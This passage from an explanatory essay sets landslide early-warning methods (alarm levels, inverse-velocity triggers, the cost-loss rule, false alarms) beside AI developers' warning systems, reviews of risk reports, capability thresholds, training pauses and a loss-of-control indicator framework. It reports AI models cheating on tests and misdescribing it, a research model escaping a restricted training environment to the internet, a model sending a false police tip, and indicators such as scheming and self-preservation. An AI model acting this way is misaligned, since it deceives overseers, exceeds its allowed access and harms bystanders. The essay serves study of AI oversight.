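Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In AISI's study of cheating, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Data from ordinary use would help because there is no test for the model to recognise, but the developer would have to detect misbehaviour among a huge number of real tasks, without the known answers that make a test easy to score.

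### METR's review of a low risk estimate

Anthropic bases its case that its models are safe enough on more than misbehaviour rates, including the limits of the models' abilities and the monitoring around them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Among other limitations, the report acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes. Either would undermine a forecast based on earlier releases.

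METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

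If METR is right about why the risk is low, the misbehaviour rate is a poor warning sign on its own. Breaking rules in 3 per cent of runs is a nuisance in a model that can do little damage, but could be disastrous in one that can breach well-defended networks. Capability has been growing quickly, so the danger could increase greatly while the rate stayed flat or fell.

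## Does a warning leave enough time to act?

Seventeen and a half hours of warning was plenty for the railway at Ooigawa, which only had to stop its trains. Agreeing to move a village and then moving it both take longer. Mines and mountain authorities therefore try to decide as much as possible before a slope starts to accelerate.

### Plans made in advance

Mines write these decisions into a trigger action response plan. For each alarm level, the plan lists the measurement that triggers it, what people must do and who is responsible. At a low level, engineers might check the instruments and take readings more often. At the highest level, everyone leaves the pit. Intrieri and colleagues say that mines often include inverse velocity in these plans because the plot is easy to read.

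They also point out that the people who run a mine's plan are at risk themselves and don't have to deal with a local authority or the public. Above a village, the people who read the instruments usually advise an authority, which then has to persuade the residents, and these steps use up lead time.

Lei and Sornette, in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, propose four alarm levels for slopes. Green means routine monitoring. Yellow means that fast movement is becoming more common at about half or more of the reliable sensors. The level rises to orange when at least one sensor records speeds too high to fit the slope's usual pattern, and to red when about half the sensors do so within a short time. They also fit a curve to predict the failure date, but that date can't raise the alarm level on its own because it is more sensitive to noise and to the fitting procedure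 than the other signs. They leave it to the people in charge of the site to decide what to do at each level.

### Setting the trigger

At the Ruinon rockslide, researchers fitted Voight's law to the slope's movement and took the 30-, 15- and 7-day alert speeds from the fitted curve. When α is 2, each speed is 1 divided by the product of A and the days left. The table shows the alert speeds for an invented slope with an estimated A of 0.01 per millimetre, and what happens if A is really 0.02.

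| Level | Intended lead time | Trigger speed | Lead time if A is really 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-alert | 30 days | 3.3 mm a day | 15 days |
| Alert | 15 days | 6.7 mm a day | 7.5 days |
| Emergency | 7 days | 14.3 mm a day | 3.5 days |

If the true value of A is twice the estimate, every alarm comes with half the intended lead time. A village that needs five days to evacuate would then have to begin at the alert, because the emergency alarm would come too late.

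Intrieri and colleagues describe another set of limits, for pit walls, based on total movement as a share of the wall's height, regardless of how long the movement takes. Cracks open at 0.1 per cent, movement accelerates at 0.6 per cent and collapse is imminent at 1 per cent. On a 300-metre wall, these are 30 centimetres, 1.8 metres and 3 metres. The limits rank the danger but don't give a lead time, because a wall might take months or hours to move from 1.8 metres to 3.

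The alarm based on 40 coal-mine failures is supposed to give three hours' warning. According to Intrieri and colleagues, it goes off when a wall's acceleration is seven times what it was 21 hours earlier. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 1.4 millimetres per hour per hour over those 21 hours would set off the alarm, signalling people to leave.

However, they also describe the two accelerations as covering the last 3 and the last 24 hours before failure. If these are averages, the three hours of warning may not exist. Suppose a wall gains almost all its speed in its last three hours. Averaging that gain over 24 hours gives an acceleration about one-eighth as large, so the ratio of the 3-hour acceleration to the 24-hour one comes close to 8, but only at the moment of collapse. The other ratios from the coal mines fit this explanation fairly well. The lengths of the periods alone would make the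 3-hour acceleration 16 times the 48-hour one, and the 24-hour acceleration twice the 48-hour one. The reported ratios were about 13 and about 2.

Before counting on three hours, a mine should therefore check its own records to see when the ratio reached seven. Intrieri and colleagues also warn that the 40 slopes probably had similar geology, and that other places may need a different ratio.

### When is it worth acting?

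Suppose acting costs C whether or not the failure comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If p is the chance of failure, acting is worthwhile when:

p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule used in weather forecasting, a warning is worth acting on when the chance of failure exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 alarms would be false, and acting on all 50 would cost as much as it saved.

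The earthquake alarms at Piton de la Fournaise would pass this test, even though only ten of the 190 (about 5 per cent) came before an eruption. With the same invented costs, acting on every alarm would cost 190 and save 500.

The loss avoided also depends on the lead time. If a warning comes so late that only half the people can get out, acting saves 25 instead of 50, and the chance of failure has to be at least 4 per cent to justify evacuating. The same evacuation therefore requires a higher chance of failure when the warning comes late than when it comes early.

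This makes it hard to decide whether to wait for more data. Suppose a slope has a 3 per cent chance of collapse, and count the harm of evacuating as 1 and the harm it prevents if the slope collapses as 50. Evacuating now is worth 0.03 × 50 − 1, or 0.5. Another day of measurements has a 90 per cent chance of showing that the slope is safe and a 10 per cent chance of showing that the risk of collapse is 30 per cent. If there is still time to save everyone tomorrow, waiting is worth 1.4, because nine times out of ten nobody has to leave. If tomorrow's evacuation would prevent only a third as much harm, waiting is worth 0.4, so evacuating now is better.

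The same rule can help decide when to end an alarm, with C as the cost of keeping people away for another week. If that cost is 1 and a collapse would cost 50, residents should stay away as long as the chance of a collapse in the coming week is above 2 per cent. The weeks they have already spent away, 62 of them at Brienz, don't affect the calculation. It also makes sense to end an alarm at a lower speed than the one that started it, because with a single limit, residents might have to leave and return repeatedly as the slope's speed hovered around it. Lei and Sornette allow a yellow alarm to return to green if the pattern of speeds goes back to normal and no other sign suggests danger.

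Forecasters rarely know p, the probability of collapse. A straight line on an inverse-velocity plot doesn't provide it, and archives contain too few non-failures to estimate it. Authorities can still use the rule in reverse. If they would spend 1 on evacuation to avoid a loss of 50, they should ask whether they would be surprised if one in 50 such slopes collapsed.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

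The evidence is mixed, and the best-known studies are about storms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

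Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported in 1998 that false alarms had little effect on whether the people they surveyed in South Carolina decided to leave. The authorities there had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in 1996 that both hit North Carolina instead.

Neither study settles the question for landslides. Simmons and Sutter used casualty data and didn't observe who took shelter, so areas with many false alarms may have differed in some other way. People in South Carolina could see that the hurricanes had struck nearby. Villagers who leave because of a slope that then slows down have no such evidence that the danger was real, and after repeated evacuations like those at Veslemannen they might well become harder to persuade.

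If a false alarm makes the next warning less effective, that damage is part of the false alarm's cost. Raising the cost of acting from 1 to 2 doubles the chance of failure needed to justify acting, from 2 to 4 per cent. That supports a somewhat higher threshold, but not waiting until collapse is likely.

### Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI developers' version of an alarm level is the capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include such thresholds. Two of them, xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores than most of the others.

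Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The second threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. As in a mine, the organisation that decides whether to stop also bears the cost of stopping. But unlike a mine collapse, which mostly threatens the mine, a dangerous model could harm people who have nothing to do with the company.

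A threshold leaves time to act only if it lies below the level at which harm becomes likely. Suppose a company needs eight months to build a safeguard and the time horizon of its models doubles every four months. The horizon will double twice while the company works, so the threshold has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous horizon. If the doubling time falls to two months, the threshold has to be set at a sixteenth. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a safety margin of this kind, measured in computing power. Setting a threshold this way requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow and an estimate of the dangerous level, and nobody has such an estimate for time horizons.

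### Pauses and halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The reasons given were the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That evidence concerned what Astra might already be able to do, so it wasn't a forecast of a future date.

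The company was also rewriting its framework, which mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules come close to the cost-loss rule. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This is sensible when a pause does far less harm than an escape. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. It also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect their real goals, according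 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The rules had a real test soon after, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person knew about the problem, so a working automatic shutdown would have helped much more than an earlier alarm.

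OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October in response to the escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot reports that the company said it would resume after checking its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break the safeguards. OpenAI also decided to replace the model involved with one from a new training run. These conditions are stricter than waiting for the danger to subside, which is often all that people below an unstable slope can do.

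OpenAI's later *Control Room* describes a faster way to stop its models, using a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed so that the models stop if it goes down. Titan had no such protection and kept diving even when some of its sensors recorded nothing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

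The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act or an automatic rule triggers the halt. With the timings from 20 September, a working 35-second halt would have cut the total time from nearly three hours to about 19 minutes. That could prevent a long attack, but the model would still have reached the internet. A fast halt helps against a single-step harm only if the warning comes first, and the monitors for running models often give little or no lead time.

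OpenAI did act before release in one case that September. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, because the company still had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI could act on this warning sign without predicting when the model would cause harm. A release is a convenient point at which to act, because the developer decides when it happens.

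OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes extending the same approach to training, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company would then need evidence of safety to continue a run even if no warning had appeared, so it would depend less on lead time. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

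Detection can also take far longer than any of these timings. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had sent a false tip to the police, and that about two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. A 35-second halt would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI had set up a process in September for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, which *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes, and released six reports covering the previous six months. Such disclosures help other developers look for the same fault, but they come too late to prevent the original incident.

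### Warning levels for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning system for loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or reverse what an AI system is doing. The proposal borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a type of behaviour that might signal the danger, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has happened.

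The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and a gradual loss of alignment during use. The warning level depends on where and how often such behaviour appears:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
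| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

Like limits on a mine wall's total movement, these levels rank the danger without giving lead times, so a government at level 3 wouldn't know whether it had years or days before level 4. Every level above 0 also depends on things that have already happened. The institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared in real use as well as in experiments, which puts the world at level 2 or higher.

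The amount of evidence that level 4 requires is also unclear. A single case could raise the level if deliberate concealment alone is enough, but if all four signs have to be present, the level might not rise until the harm was widespread.

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Ritika Verma, one of the framework's creators, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people can still reverse the problem at level 3 but may begin to lose that ability at level 4. Governments would therefore have to act by level 3, and new laws or international agreements can take years. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, another of its creators, expects people to lose control gradually. That would help only if someone measured how fast they were losing it, and incident counts are a poor guide to that.

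The institute argues that governments should treat the risk as a priority even if the worst case has only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Under the cost-loss rule, a 5 per cent chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avoid. For a loss on that scale, the rule would justify many precautions, and governments would not need to wait for level 4 to take them. But the loss avoided depends on how well the precaution works. One that would prevent only a tenth of the damage is worth at most 0.5 per cent of the total loss, so governments need evidence that their safeguards work as well as evidence about the danger.
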